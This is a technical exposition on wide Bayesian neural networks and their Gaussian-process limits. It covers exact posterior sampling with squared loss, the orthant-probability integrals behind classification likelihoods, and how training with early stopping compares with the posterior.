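| 0 | 0.2% higher |
| 2 | 0.3% lower |
| 4 | 10% higher |
| 6 | 66% higher |

So the approximation is excellent for typical outputs and poor for extreme ones, and conditioning makes it worse when the training data require extreme outputs. That can happen with squared loss if the targets are large compared with the scale of the kernel. The risk is less clear under the step likelihood, since a pattern of signs doesn't require any single output to be large.

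Researchers have tested finite-width posteriors directly on small problems. Hron and colleagues drew 2 million random networks at each of four widths and accepted each network with probability equal to its Gaussian likelihood, which yields exact posterior samples. The networks had one-dimensional inputs and three hidden layers with a smooth S-shaped unit. At widths 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they accepted 3,187, 6,796, 8,348 and 8,596 networks. The posterior mean and covariance at 100 test points approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew, and by width 1,000 the predictions were indistinguishable from the Gaussian process's in the plots. Matthews and colleagues also compared finite Bayesian networks with their Gaussian-process counterparts and found close agreement in several cases. They suggested that some published results on Bayesian deep learning would have been much the same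 with a Gaussian process.

In the first of these tests, the acceptance rate was about 0.43% at the largest width, so the factor 1/P(S) in the worst-case bound was only about 230. Rejection sampling is practical only when P(S) is fairly large, which is also when the worst-case bound is tightest. These tests support the limit on small datasets but leave open how well it holds on thousands of images.

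Celli also applies Bayes' rule to the corrected prior. For a bounded continuous likelihood, an expansion of order m gives a posterior whose total variation error is of order n^−m, compared with 1/n for the plain Gaussian limit. With Gaussian noise, the corrected posterior has an explicit formula, a Gaussian density times a polynomial. However, high-degree polynomials oscillate, and in Celli's plots the highest-order expansion gives the best approximation at very large widths but gets worse at small ones. The corrected density above turns negative near y = 1.7 when the layer has three units or fewer. The number of coefficients in the fourth-degree term grows like the fourth power of the number of inputs, which rules out a direct calculation for 10,000 images. The constant in front of n^−m still depends on the data.

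### The kernel stays fixed

Even where the limit is accurate, it describes a restricted kind of learning. The kernel K depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels, which enter only when one conditions on them. But in a trained network, one might expect the hidden layers to develop features suited to the task, so that the last layer receives more similar representations for two images of odd digits than for an odd and an even one. Helias and colleagues call this feature learning and regard it as central to explaining why neural networks outperform their Gaussian-process limits and need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

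The last hidden layer of a finite network produces a random kernel K̂. Because the likelihood is at most 1, the posterior probability of any event is at most its prior probability divided by the marginal likelihood P(S). As the width grows with the data fixed, the prior probability that K̂ differs noticeably from the limiting kernel K falls roughly exponentially, while P(S) converges to a fixed value. The posterior probability of a noticeable difference therefore also goes to zero, whatever the labels are.

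Individual weights hardly change either. Suppose the hidden values h_j are fixed with an average square of 1, the output weights have variance 1/n, and the only training example has target y. Conditioning on f(x) = y gives the output weight v_j a posterior mean of y h_j/n. For n = 1,024 and y = 1, the shift is about 0.001, while the prior standard deviation is 0.03. The network still fits the example because the 1,024 small shifts all change the output in the same direction. Hron and colleagues proved more generally that if one rescales the weights to have a fixed prior variance, the posterior of any finite set of them, excluding the output bias, converges to the prior. They caution that one can infer little from this about any particular finite network.

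### When hidden features do adapt

The argument about K̂ holds only if the width is large compared with −ln P(S), which tends to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. A marginal likelihood of 10^−800 gives −ln P(S) ≈ 1,800, which is larger than the odd-and-even network's width of 1,024 units per layer. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that this network's kernel adapts to its labels.

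This suggests studying a different limit, in which the width and the number of training examples go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. In the last chapter of their lecture notes, Helias and colleagues present two theories of how the kernel changes in this limit. In the first, originally derived for deep linear networks, the posterior behaves as if the kernel had only been multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. The second lets the kernel change more flexibly, and they also explain how the two are related. The difference matters for classification because multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves the probability of every sign pattern the same, so under the step likelihood rescaling alone does not change the predicted labels.

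Another route is to change the scaling of the output weights. The scaling that leads to the Gaussian process divides the sum over n hidden units by √n. Mean-field scaling divides it by n instead, so by the law of large numbers the prior over functions shrinks to a single function, which is zero everywhere if the weights have mean zero. The hidden units then have to change substantially to reach targets of ordinary size. This route works only for likelihoods that depend on the size of the output, such as those behind squared loss and cross-entropy. Dividing every output by a further √n doesn't change its sign, so the posterior under a step likelihood is the same with both scalings, provided that any output bias shrinks by the same factor.

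One can also change the prior on the weights so that the kernel stays random at infinite width. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study networks in which all the weights leaving a given hidden unit share one random variance. The weights are then dependent and can have heavy tails, which the researchers consider more realistic because trained weights show both properties. The outputs then follow a mixture of Gaussians with different covariance matrices at infinite width, as they do at finite width.

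Apollonio and colleagues proved that with Gaussian noise the limiting posterior is also a Gaussian mixture if the random covariance matrix is invertible, and they give mild conditions for invertibility. Conditioning on the data raises the probability of the covariance matrices under which the observed labels are more likely. Because the prior never concentrates on a single kernel, the kernel can depend on the labels even at infinite width. Some mixtures are too simple for this to matter in classification. For example, when only the last layer's variance and the noise variance are random, the limit is a Student-t process. This is a Gaussian process times a random overall scale, so it gives every labelling the same prior probability as the Gaussian process does.

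### Variational approximations against the limiting posterior

Because the Gaussian-process posterior is correct for very wide networks on fixed data, researchers can use it to check methods that directly approximate the posterior over a network's weights. The most common is mean-field variational inference, which is unrelated to the mean-field scaling above. It considers only distributions in which the weights are independent normal variables, and picks the one closest to the true posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

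The mean-field approximation can fail completely on wide networks. Coker and colleagues proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) that for odd, Lipschitz activation functions, such as tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The proof uses the fact that the best approximation must do at least as well as the prior, which caps its divergence from the prior at a value that doesn't grow with the width.

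In the one-example calculation, the exact posterior shifts v_j by an amount proportional to h_j, which depends on the weights feeding unit j. An approximation with independent weights can't represent that dependence and can only shift v_j by a constant. For an odd unit, h_j averages to zero under the prior, so constant shifts contribute nothing on average. ReLU isn't odd, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

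A popular remedy is to give the data more weight by raising the likelihood to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out what this does in networks with one hidden layer of linear units, for temperatures T = τ/n^c that fall with the width n:

| Exponent c | Predictive mean in the limit | Predictive variance in the limit |
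|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Prior value | Prior value |
| 1/2 | Can match the Gaussian-process posterior, for a suitable τ | Prior value |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Least-squares fit | Prior value |
| 1 | Least-squares fit | Can match the Gaussian-process posterior, for a suitable τ |
| Above 1 | Least-squares fit | Zero |

No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance. Several earlier papers recommended temperatures of order 1/n, which at best give the right variance around a mean that fits the training data by least squares, without regularization towards the prior.

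## Squared loss: sampling the exact posterior

When the likelihood is Gaussian, the Gaussian-process posterior that these variational approximations fail to match can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Suppose there are m training inputs with targets **y** = (y₁, …, y_m), each +1 or −1, and t test inputs with latent outputs **f**∗. In the odd-and-even experiment, m is 10,000 and t is 100. Squared loss corresponds to the noise model y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where the ε_i are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance σ².

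### Conditioning on the targets

The kernel gives the covariance matrices K for pairs of training inputs, K∗ for pairs of one training and one test input, and K∗∗ for pairs of test inputs. Under the prior, **y** and **f**∗ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The noise adds σ² to the variance of each target without changing the covariances between targets, so **y** has covariance matrix K + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The covariance between **y** and **f**∗ is K∗.

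Now subtract from the test outputs a particular linear function of the targets:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{f}_* - A\mathbf{y}, \qquad A = K_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$$

The covariance between **r** and **y** is K∗ᵀ − K∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(K + σ²I), which is zero. Since **r** and **y** are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent, and learning the targets leaves the distribution of **r** unchanged. The test outputs are therefore a known vector, A**y**, plus a random vector **r** with mean zero. The posterior is Gaussian, with

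$$\text{mean} = K_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{covariance} = K_{**} - K_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_*$$

The mean at each test input is a weighted sum of the training targets. The covariance is the prior covariance minus a term for the information gained from the training data. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, this covariance depends on the training inputs but not on their targets. For example, randomly shuffling all the MNIST labels would change the posterior means but not the posterior covariance of the latent outputs.

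### The three-input example

Take the three inputs from the network with two hidden layers, where every latent output has variance 1 and every pair has correlation 1/2. Two of them are training inputs labelled +1, the third is the test input, and the noise is negligible. Then

$$K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2\\ 1/2 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{4}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1/2\\ -1/2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2\\ 1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

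and A = (1/3, 1/3). The posterior mean of the test output is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and its variance is 1 − (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. The test output is positive with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2/3}{\sqrt{2/3}}\right) = \Phi(0.816) \approx 0.793$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Without any data the probability would be 1/2. If the two training labels were +1 and −1, the mean would be 0 and the variance still 2/3, so the probability would go back to 1/2.

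### The marginal likelihood

The targets themselves are a Gaussian vector with covariance K + σ²I, so the log of their probability density is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma^2 I)\;-\;\tfrac{m}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term measures how well the targets agree with the kernel. In the example with two training inputs, it is −2/3 for equal labels and −2 for opposite ones, because the two outputs are positively correlated under the prior. The second term doesn't depend on the targets. Its determinant grows with the volume over which the prior spreads its probability, and a prior that covers more target vectors has to give each of them a lower density. The third term is a constant.

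Rasmussen and Williams illustrate the trade-off with data drawn from a Gaussian process whose functions vary over distances of about 1, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. A kernel with a characteristic distance of 0.3 could fit the same points with almost no noise, while one with a distance of 3 needed noise of standard deviation 0.89 to account for most of the variation. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the original settings. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, calls maximising the marginal likelihood the gold standard for choosing kernel parameters. Mingard and colleagues more simply copied the weight variances from the distribution that initialises training, adding a small bias.

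This formula gives the density at the vector of exact targets, not P(S), the probability that every latent output has the right sign. For the two training inputs, the density is 0.094 at (+1, +1) and 0.025 at (+1, −1), a ratio of 3.8. The probabilities of the corresponding sign patterns are 1/3 and 1/6, a ratio of 2. So the formula can't replace the marginal likelihood in the ratio P(f)/P(S).

### From latent outputs to labellings

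The posterior gives real numbers, and the experiments need the probabilities of labellings. For one test input the formula with Φ is enough. For a hundred test inputs, the probability of a labelling is the probability that a hundred correlated normal variables all have prescribed signs, which has no general closed form. Mingard and colleagues estimated it by counting. The whole procedure is:

1. Compute K, K∗ and K∗∗ with the kernel recursion, and add σ² to the diagonal of K.
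2. Find the lower-triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = K + σ²I (the Cholesky factorisation).
3. Solve LLᵀ**α** = **y** and LV = K∗. The posterior mean is K∗ᵀ**α** and the posterior covariance is K∗∗ − VᵀV.
4. Factorise the posterior covariance in the same way, as L∗L∗ᵀ.
5. Draw a vector **z** of t independent standard normal numbers and compute **f**∗ = mean + L∗**z**.
6. Threshold each entry of **f**∗ at 0 and record the resulting labelling.
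7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 N times. The estimate of P_B(f|S) is the number of times f came up, divided by N.

Step 5 works because **z** has identity covariance, so L∗**z** has covariance L∗L∗ᵀ. Step 2 avoids the matrix inverse in the formulas by computing L, which lets a computer solve each system one unknown at a time. This is faster than inverting the matrix and loses less numerical precision. L also gives the determinant term in the marginal likelihood, since ½ log det(K + σ²I) is the sum of the logs of the diagonal entries of L.

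In the three-input example, L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). Step 3 gives **α** = (2/3, 2/3) and V = (0.5, 0.289). The squared entries of V sum to 1/3, so the variance is 2/3, as before. A thousand draws would give about 793 ± 13 positive test outputs.

### Time and memory

With 10,000 training images, K has 100 million entries and takes 800 megabytes in double precision. The factorisation in step 2 takes about m³/6 operations, or 1.7 × 10¹¹, which a modern processor can do in a few seconds. Solving each triangular system takes m²/2 operations, so the hundred test images need another 5 × 10⁹. For an architecture with pooling, computing the kernel entries can take far longer than all of this.

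Drawing samples takes little computation by comparison. Each draw multiplies a 100-by-100 triangular matrix by a vector, about 5,000 operations, so a million draws take about as much computation as solving the triangular systems. Estimating optimiser probabilities with the same precision requires training a million networks.

Doubling the size of the training set multiplies the computing time by eight and the memory by four. The film-review dataset that Mingard and colleagues used has 45,000 training examples, and its kernel matrix takes up 16 gigabytes. A million examples would need 8 terabytes.

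### What "exact" covers

Researchers call this method exact because every draw in step 5 comes from the true posterior of the Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, up to rounding error. The only other error comes from counting a finite number of draws, N, and it shrinks like 1/√N.

The draws are not exact for a network with 1,024 units per layer, whose posterior may differ from that of the Gaussian process by an amount that current theory can't usefully bound. They are also not exact for classification, because regression requires numerical targets for the labels and the result depends on which numbers one picks. In the three-input example, the probability is 0.793 with targets of ±1, 0.66 with ±1/2, and 0.95 with ±2. Multiplying the kernel by 4 has the same effect as halving the targets. Under the step likelihood, the probability is 3/4 for any scale of the kernel.

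Mingard and colleagues concede that their procedure may not be fully Bayesian, since it treats the labels as noisy real numbers during training and as thresholded signs at test time, but they believe the difference is small.

They also set the noise variance to σ² = 0.002, to mimic a network that SGD has trained to a small squared loss. The noise variance is the model's expected squared difference between a latent output and its target. At this setting the posterior standard deviation of any training output is at most 0.045, so posterior samples will nearly always get the training labels right unless the kernel makes some targets very hard to fit. In the three-input example, the probability is 0.7929 without noise and 0.7925 with this noise, but a variance of 1 would lower it to 0.67.

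The value 0.002 stands in for the behaviour of SGD and was not measured from it. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training as soon as every training image had the right label. An output of 0.1 for a target of 1 counts as correct but has a squared error of 0.81, so a network that has just reached full training accuracy may have a much larger loss than the model assumes.

A little noise also makes the computation more numerically stable. If two training images are nearly identical, K is close to singular and its factorisation can fail. Adding σ² to the diagonal prevents this by raising every eigenvalue by σ².

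### Labellings too rare to count

A labelling with posterior probability p comes up about Np times in N draws, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). The relative error is 10% for a labelling that has come up a hundred times and about 30% for one that has come up ten times. If a labelling never comes up, we can conclude only that its probability is probably below about 3/N. Mingard and colleagues typically drew between 10⁵ and 10⁷ samples. If a labelling came up fewer than ten times, they placed it on the axes of their graphs, because its frequency was too unreliable to plot.

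Of the 2^100 possible labellings of the test images, counting can therefore measure only the few that carry most of the posterior probability.

Single images don't have this problem, because Φ gives the probability of misclassifying one image, however small that probability is. Mingard and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 10 million samples, though, so their values stop at 10⁻⁷. They found that a few images accounted for most of the errors, and that errors on different images were close to independent. Multiplying the single-image probabilities gave nearly the same value for a labelling as counting samples did. One could use such products to extrapolate to labellings with dozens of errors, but this comparison covers only labellings frequent enough to count, and a weak dependence between images could add up to a large error in the product over a hundred images.

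They also ran preliminary tests of expectation propagation on the squared-loss posterior, but it introduced significant systematic errors. They switched to the step likelihood to cover labellings with test errors from 0% to 100%.

### Updating draws from the prior

For larger training sets, several methods avoid factorising the full matrix. One of them, pathwise conditioning, follows directly from the derivation of the posterior. The vector **r** has the same distribution before and after conditioning, so one can make a draw of it from the prior. Simulate the latent outputs **f** and **f**∗ at the training and test inputs, add simulated noise **ε** to **f**, and compute **r** = **f**∗ − A(**f** + **ε**). Adding A**y** with the real targets gives a posterior draw:

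$$\mathbf{f}_*^{\text{post}} = \mathbf{f}_* + K_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Suppose a prior draw in the three-input example gives 0.2 and −0.6 at the training inputs and −0.3 at the test input. The draw falls short of the two targets by 0.8 and 1.6. Multiplying each shortfall by 1/3 and adding the results gives a correction of 0.8, which moves the test output from −0.3 to 0.5 and changes the predicted label.

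*Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) traces the rule to Georges Matheron's work in geostatistics. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains that the rule samples before conditioning, whereas the usual method samples after. The step that takes the most computation, solving one linear system, doesn't depend on the test inputs, so a single solution is enough to evaluate the same posterior function at any number of inputs.

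That saving is of little use for counting labellings, which needs few test inputs but very many samples. The standard method solves about a hundred linear systems regardless of the number of samples, whereas pathwise conditioning solves one per sample. With 10,000 training images and a million samples, pathwise conditioning takes about 10¹⁴ operations even when the factor L is already in memory, several hundred times as many as the whole standard procedure.

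Pathwise conditioning also needs draws from the prior at all the training inputs, which normally requires a separate factorisation. Lin discusses random features as an approximation that takes less computation. For a neural-network kernel, a wide network with random weights can be used instead, since it is an approximate draw from the prior.

### Sample-then-optimise

The second method turns sampling into training. Suppose the latent output is a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(x), with standard normal weights. This describes a network whose hidden layers never change. Let Φ be the matrix of features at the training inputs, with one row per input. Draw a weight vector **w**₀ from the prior, add fresh noise **ε** to the targets, and find the weights that minimise

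$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \Phi\mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{y}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon})\rVert^2 + \frac12\,\lVert \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_0\rVert^2$$

The minimiser is an exact draw from the posterior over weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\mathbf{w} = H^{-1}\Big(\mathbf{w}_0 + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^{\top}(\mathbf{y}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon})\Big), \qquad H = I + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^{\top}\Phi$$

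This is a linear function of the Gaussian vectors **w**₀ and **ε**, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is H⁻¹Φᵀ**y**/σ², the posterior mean of the weights. Inside the bracket, **w**₀ contributes covariance I and the noise contributes ΦᵀΦ/σ², which add up to H. The covariance of **w** is therefore H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹, the posterior covariance.

Papandreou and Yuille published the method in 2010, according to *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022). Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani worked on it in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* (workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*, 2017). *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that the method is equivalent to pathwise conditioning when the number of features is finite.

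Without noise, the recipe becomes ordinary training, which starts at random weights and runs gradient descent on the squared loss until the model fits the targets exactly. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect some training output, and in all other directions they keep their random starting values. Suppose the two-weight network starts with weights 0.2 and −0.6, and the only training example is a, with target +1. The output at a is just the first weight, so training moves that weight to 1 and leaves the second at −0.6. The output at c becomes 0.87 − 0.3 = 0.57. Over many random starts, this output has mean 0.87 and variance 0.25, which match the posterior mean and variance from the formulas.

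Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, applied this to wide networks. If training changes only the output weights, each trained network is an exact draw from the Gaussian-process posterior in the infinite-width limit. If training changes every layer, the outputs still follow a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. Its mean has the same form as before but uses the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the gradients of the latent output at two inputs with respect to all the weights. Its covariance depends on both kernels. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) modifies the training procedure so that infinitely wide networks with all layers trained are exact posterior samples, but from the posterior of a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel.

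Training only the output weights in this way provably samples from the Bayesian posterior, but people don't train networks this way in practice. Mingard and colleagues trained all the layers, so this result doesn't imply that their trained networks agree with the posterior. Training only the output weights would also fail in their setting, because a layer of 1,024 units has too few output weights to match 10,000 arbitrary targets exactly.

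### Iterative solvers

Both alternatives still require solving a large linear system or an equivalent optimisation problem. The vector **v** that solves (K + σ²I)**v** = **b** also minimises ½**v**ᵀ(K + σ²I)**v** − **v**ᵀ**b**, so gradient descent can approximate it. Each step needs only a matrix multiplication, which can compute the kernel entries in batches without storing the whole matrix. Lin stresses that this approximates the posterior of the exact model up to a chosen tolerance. Many other scalable methods change the model instead, for example by summarising the training set with a much smaller set of "inducing points".

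Lin reports speed-ups of up to 72 times over established iterative approaches and results on datasets of up to five million examples. The experiments on the largest datasets relied on a special structure in the kernel matrix that kernel matrices for ordinary image sets generally lack.

At 10,000 images, an iterative solver is unlikely to be faster than the direct method. Multiplying a vector by K takes 10⁸ operations, and the standard procedure solves 101 systems, one for the mean and one for each test image. An iterative solver would have to finish in about 17 steps per system to use less arithmetic than the factorisation. Convergence is usually slow when the noise variance is as small as 0.002, because the eigenvalues of K + σ²I then range over many orders of magnitude.

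Full convergence may not be necessary. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lin, Antorán et al., 2023) found that stochastic gradient descent often gave accurate predictions long before it reached the optimum, with distributions close to the true posterior both where data were plentiful and far from any data.

Solver errors too small to notice in the test accuracy can still distort the probabilities of rare labellings. If an unconverged solver shifts the mean of one test output towards zero by a tenth of a standard deviation, it raises a 20% chance of the wrong label to about 23%. If the mean was four standard deviations from zero, the same shift raises the chance of the wrong label from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about 50%.

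## Why classification has no tractable posterior

Likelihoods designed for labels don't need the numerical targets that squared loss requires, but none of them gives a Gaussian posterior.

### Four likelihoods for labels

Each likelihood converts a latent output f into the probability of a label y, which is +1 or −1 when there are two classes:

- step: 1 if yf > 0, and 0 otherwise
- probit: Φ(yf)
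- logistic: 1/(1 + exp(−yf))
- softmax, for C classes with one latent output each: exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j) for class k

The negative log of the logistic likelihood is the cross-entropy loss, and softmax with two classes is the logistic likelihood applied to f₁ − f₂. The three two-class likelihoods all take the label to be the sign of the latent output plus random noise, and they differ only in the noise. It is standard normal for the probit likelihood, logistic with standard deviation 1.8 for the logistic likelihood, and zero for the step likelihood.

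### Why the product is not Gaussian

The log of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of f. Multiplying densities adds their logs, so the posterior is Gaussian only if the log likelihood is also quadratic. None of the three log likelihoods is quadratic, because for a label of +1 each levels off at zero when f is large and positive, and falls without limit (or jumps to −∞, for the step) when f is negative.

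A single training input shows the size of the effect. Suppose its latent output has a standard normal prior and its label is +1. Under the step likelihood, the posterior is the positive half of the bell curve, with mean 0.80 and variance 0.36. Its peak is at zero, the edge of the allowed region. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put 9% of its probability on negative outputs, which the label rules out. Under the probit likelihood, the posterior has density 2φ(f)Φ(f), mean 0.56 and variance 0.68, and is only slightly skewed.

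With m training inputs, the step likelihood cuts the Gaussian prior off everywhere except where all m outputs have the right sign. The marginal likelihood is the prior probability of that region:

$$P(S) = \int_{y_1 f_1 > 0,\;\dots,\;y_m f_m > 0} \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f};\, 0,\, K)\; d\mathbf{f}$$

This is an orthant probability, the probability that every coordinate of a Gaussian vector has a prescribed sign. An orthant generalizes a quadrant to more than two dimensions. For the odd-and-even network, the integral has 10,000 dimensions. With C classes, where the largest latent output decides the label, each training example imposes C − 1 inequalities, so with ten classes the integral would have 90,000 dimensions.

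### The three-input example, exactly

Orthant probabilities have simple formulas in two and three dimensions. For two outputs with correlation ρ,

$$P(+,+) = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

With ρ = 1/2, this is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The two-weight network gives the same answer, because inputs with correlation 1/2 lie 60° apart and a random direction has probability 120/360 of being within 90° of both.

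The third dimension follows from symmetry, because flipping all the signs leaves a Gaussian with mean zero unchanged. The probabilities that the first two, the last two, and the outer two outputs are both positive therefore add up to 2P(+,+,+) + 1/2. Each of the three is 1/3, so P(+,+,+) = (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. Given two training labels of +1, the third label is + with probability

$$\frac{P(+,+,+)}{P(+,+)} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = \frac34$$

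Squared loss gave 0.793. It fixed both training outputs at 1. Under the step likelihood, they can take any positive value and average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.63, and small values give little information about the output at the test input.

With four or more inputs, the symmetry argument no longer works, and there is no general closed formula. A few special kernels still have one, but kernels computed from real images do not. For example, if every pair of outputs has correlation 1/2, we can write each output as f_i = (z_i − z₀)/√2 with independent standard normal z's. All m outputs are positive exactly when z₀ is the smallest of the m + 1 z's, which has probability 1/(m + 1). After m positive labels, the next label is therefore positive with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Setting m = 2 gives 3/4 again.

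### A known family with the same integral inside

The posterior in classification now has a known form for the probit likelihood, although it is common to read otherwise. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (Durante, 2018) proved that a Gaussian prior on the coefficients of a probit regression gives a posterior in the unified skew-normal family, introduced in 2006. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) extended the result to functions, showing that the exact posterior of a Gaussian-process classifier with a probit likelihood is a skew Gaussian process.

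One can build a unified skew-normal vector by drawing two correlated Gaussian vectors and keeping the first only when every coordinate of the second exceeds a threshold. For the posterior of a probit classifier, the first vector holds the latent outputs of interest, and the second holds each training output plus noise, multiplied by its label. The posterior under the step likelihood has the same structure without the noise.

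The formulas are explicit, but they still contain the intractable integral. The normalising constant is the marginal likelihood, which under the probit likelihood is an orthant probability for a Gaussian vector with covariance K + I. The probability of a new label is a ratio of two such probabilities, one in m + 1 dimensions and one in m, like the ratio of 1/4 to 1/3 above. Benavoli and colleagues therefore call their solution "semi-analytical".

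With a logistic likelihood, the marginal likelihood is an average of orthant probabilities over all possible noise variances, because logistic noise is normal noise with a random variance. Onorati and Liseo (2022) use this fact in *An Extension of the Unified Skew-Normal Family of Distributions* and estimate the average by importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and reweights the draws.

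Knowing the family does make exact sampling easier. Under the step likelihood, a draw of the test outputs is

$$\mathbf{f}_* = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{r}$$

where **f** is a draw of the training outputs from the prior, restricted to the right signs, and **r** is the same independent Gaussian remainder as under squared loss. All the difficulty is in drawing **f**. Durante tested the probit version of this sampler on gene-expression data, with 517 coefficients and a few dozen tissue samples. It produced 887 independent draws per second, against 13 to 19 correlated or independent draws for three standard Markov chain methods, which explore the posterior step by step.

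The advantage shrinks as the number of training examples grows. *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* (Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) puts the practical limit of the closed-form expressions at a few hundred observations, but cites numerical methods that exploit low-rank structure in the covariance matrix and have reached tens of thousands. So "intractable" means that the exact answer takes too much computation for thousands of images and many labellings, which is why researchers use expectation propagation.

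### What the scale of the outputs does

The step likelihood depends only on the signs of the outputs, and multiplying each output by its own positive constant leaves those signs unchanged. P(S) therefore depends only on the correlations between outputs, not on the scale of the kernel. So in a ReLU network without biases, neither the variance of the initial weights nor the overall brightness of an image affects the posterior probability of a labelling.

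With the probit likelihood the scale matters, because the noise has a fixed variance of 1. Multiplying the kernel by a constant changes how large the outputs are relative to that noise. In the three-input example, the probability that the test output is positive, given two labels of +1, is:

| Kernel multiplied by | Step | Probit | Squared loss, targets ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.635 | 0.949 |
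| 1 | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.793 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.658 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.533 |

A larger kernel has opposite effects under the probit likelihood and squared loss. Under the probit, the noise becomes small relative to the function values, so the labels become more informative and the result approaches that of the step likelihood. Under squared loss, a target of 1 becomes small relative to typical function values, so it is weak evidence about the function's sign at other inputs. The logistic likelihood behaves like the probit with somewhat more noise.

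Mingard and colleagues checked how much the choice between step and probit mattered for their network on MNIST. Across 100 labellings, ranging from no test errors to all wrong, the log probabilities differed by 0.013% on average and 0.58% at most. For a labelling with probability 10^−100, this changes the probability by a factor of 1.03 on average and about 4 at most. The table suggests why the gap was so small. For their cross-entropy experiments they typically left pixel values between 0 and 255, which makes the kernel about 65,000 times larger than pixel values between 0 and 1 would. If this check used the same inputs, noise of variance 1 could hardly have made a difference, and the agreement is weak evidence about networks with small outputs.

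### Is the step a "low-temperature" cross-entropy?

Mingard and colleagues describe the step likelihood as a "low temperature" version of the cross-entropy loss, but whether that is right depends on what the temperature divides.

The description is correct if the temperature divides the latent output. The logistic likelihood then approaches the step function as the temperature falls, and the answer in the three-input example tends to 3/4.

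In Bayesian deep learning, however, "temperature" usually means raising the whole likelihood to the power β = 1/T, as in the tempered variational approximations. This is like having β copies of every training example, and it leads to a different limit. As β increases, the likelihood favors larger training outputs more strongly while the prior's penalty on them stays the same, so the outputs grow roughly like ln β. In the example, the most probable value of both training outputs is 3.7 at β = 100 and 7.6 at β = 10,000. The test output has a mean two-thirds as large and a standard deviation that stays below 1, so the probability that it is positive is above 99% at β = 100 and tends to 1 as β grows.

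### Stopping at the first epoch without errors

Mingard and colleagues justify pairing the step likelihood with cross-entropy training by noting that their runs normally stop at the first epoch (pass through the training set) without training errors. At that point we know only that the network classifies every training example correctly, which is exactly what the step likelihood conditions on.

But a run that stops as soon as the labels are right is not a random draw from all the networks with the right labels. The two-weight network is small enough to check. Its training data are a = + and b = −, the test input is c, and the posterior probability that c is + is 2/3. Start from random weights and run gradient descent on the cross-entropy in very small steps until both labels are right. The four possible starting situations are equally likely:

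| At the start | Where training stops | Chance that c is + |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | Immediately | 2/3 |
| Only b wrong | w₂ just below zero, w₁ positive | 1 |
| Only a wrong | w₁ just above zero, w₂ negative | 0 |
| Both wrong | One weight at zero, the other already across | 1/2 |

The average is 13/24, or 0.54. Three-quarters of the runs end on the edge of the region with the right labels, whereas the posterior spreads its probability over the whole region.

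If training continues, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow, and the weights keep changing direction. Mingard and colleagues cite a theorem by Soudry and colleagues (2018) that gradient descent in unregularised logistic regression ends up at the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes with the widest gap. For the two-weight network, that solution points halfway between a and −b. Training therefore ends up labelling c as + from every starting point, so the probability of that label rises to 1. Training forever has the same limit as raising the likelihood to a growing power, and this limit is unrelated to the step likelihood.

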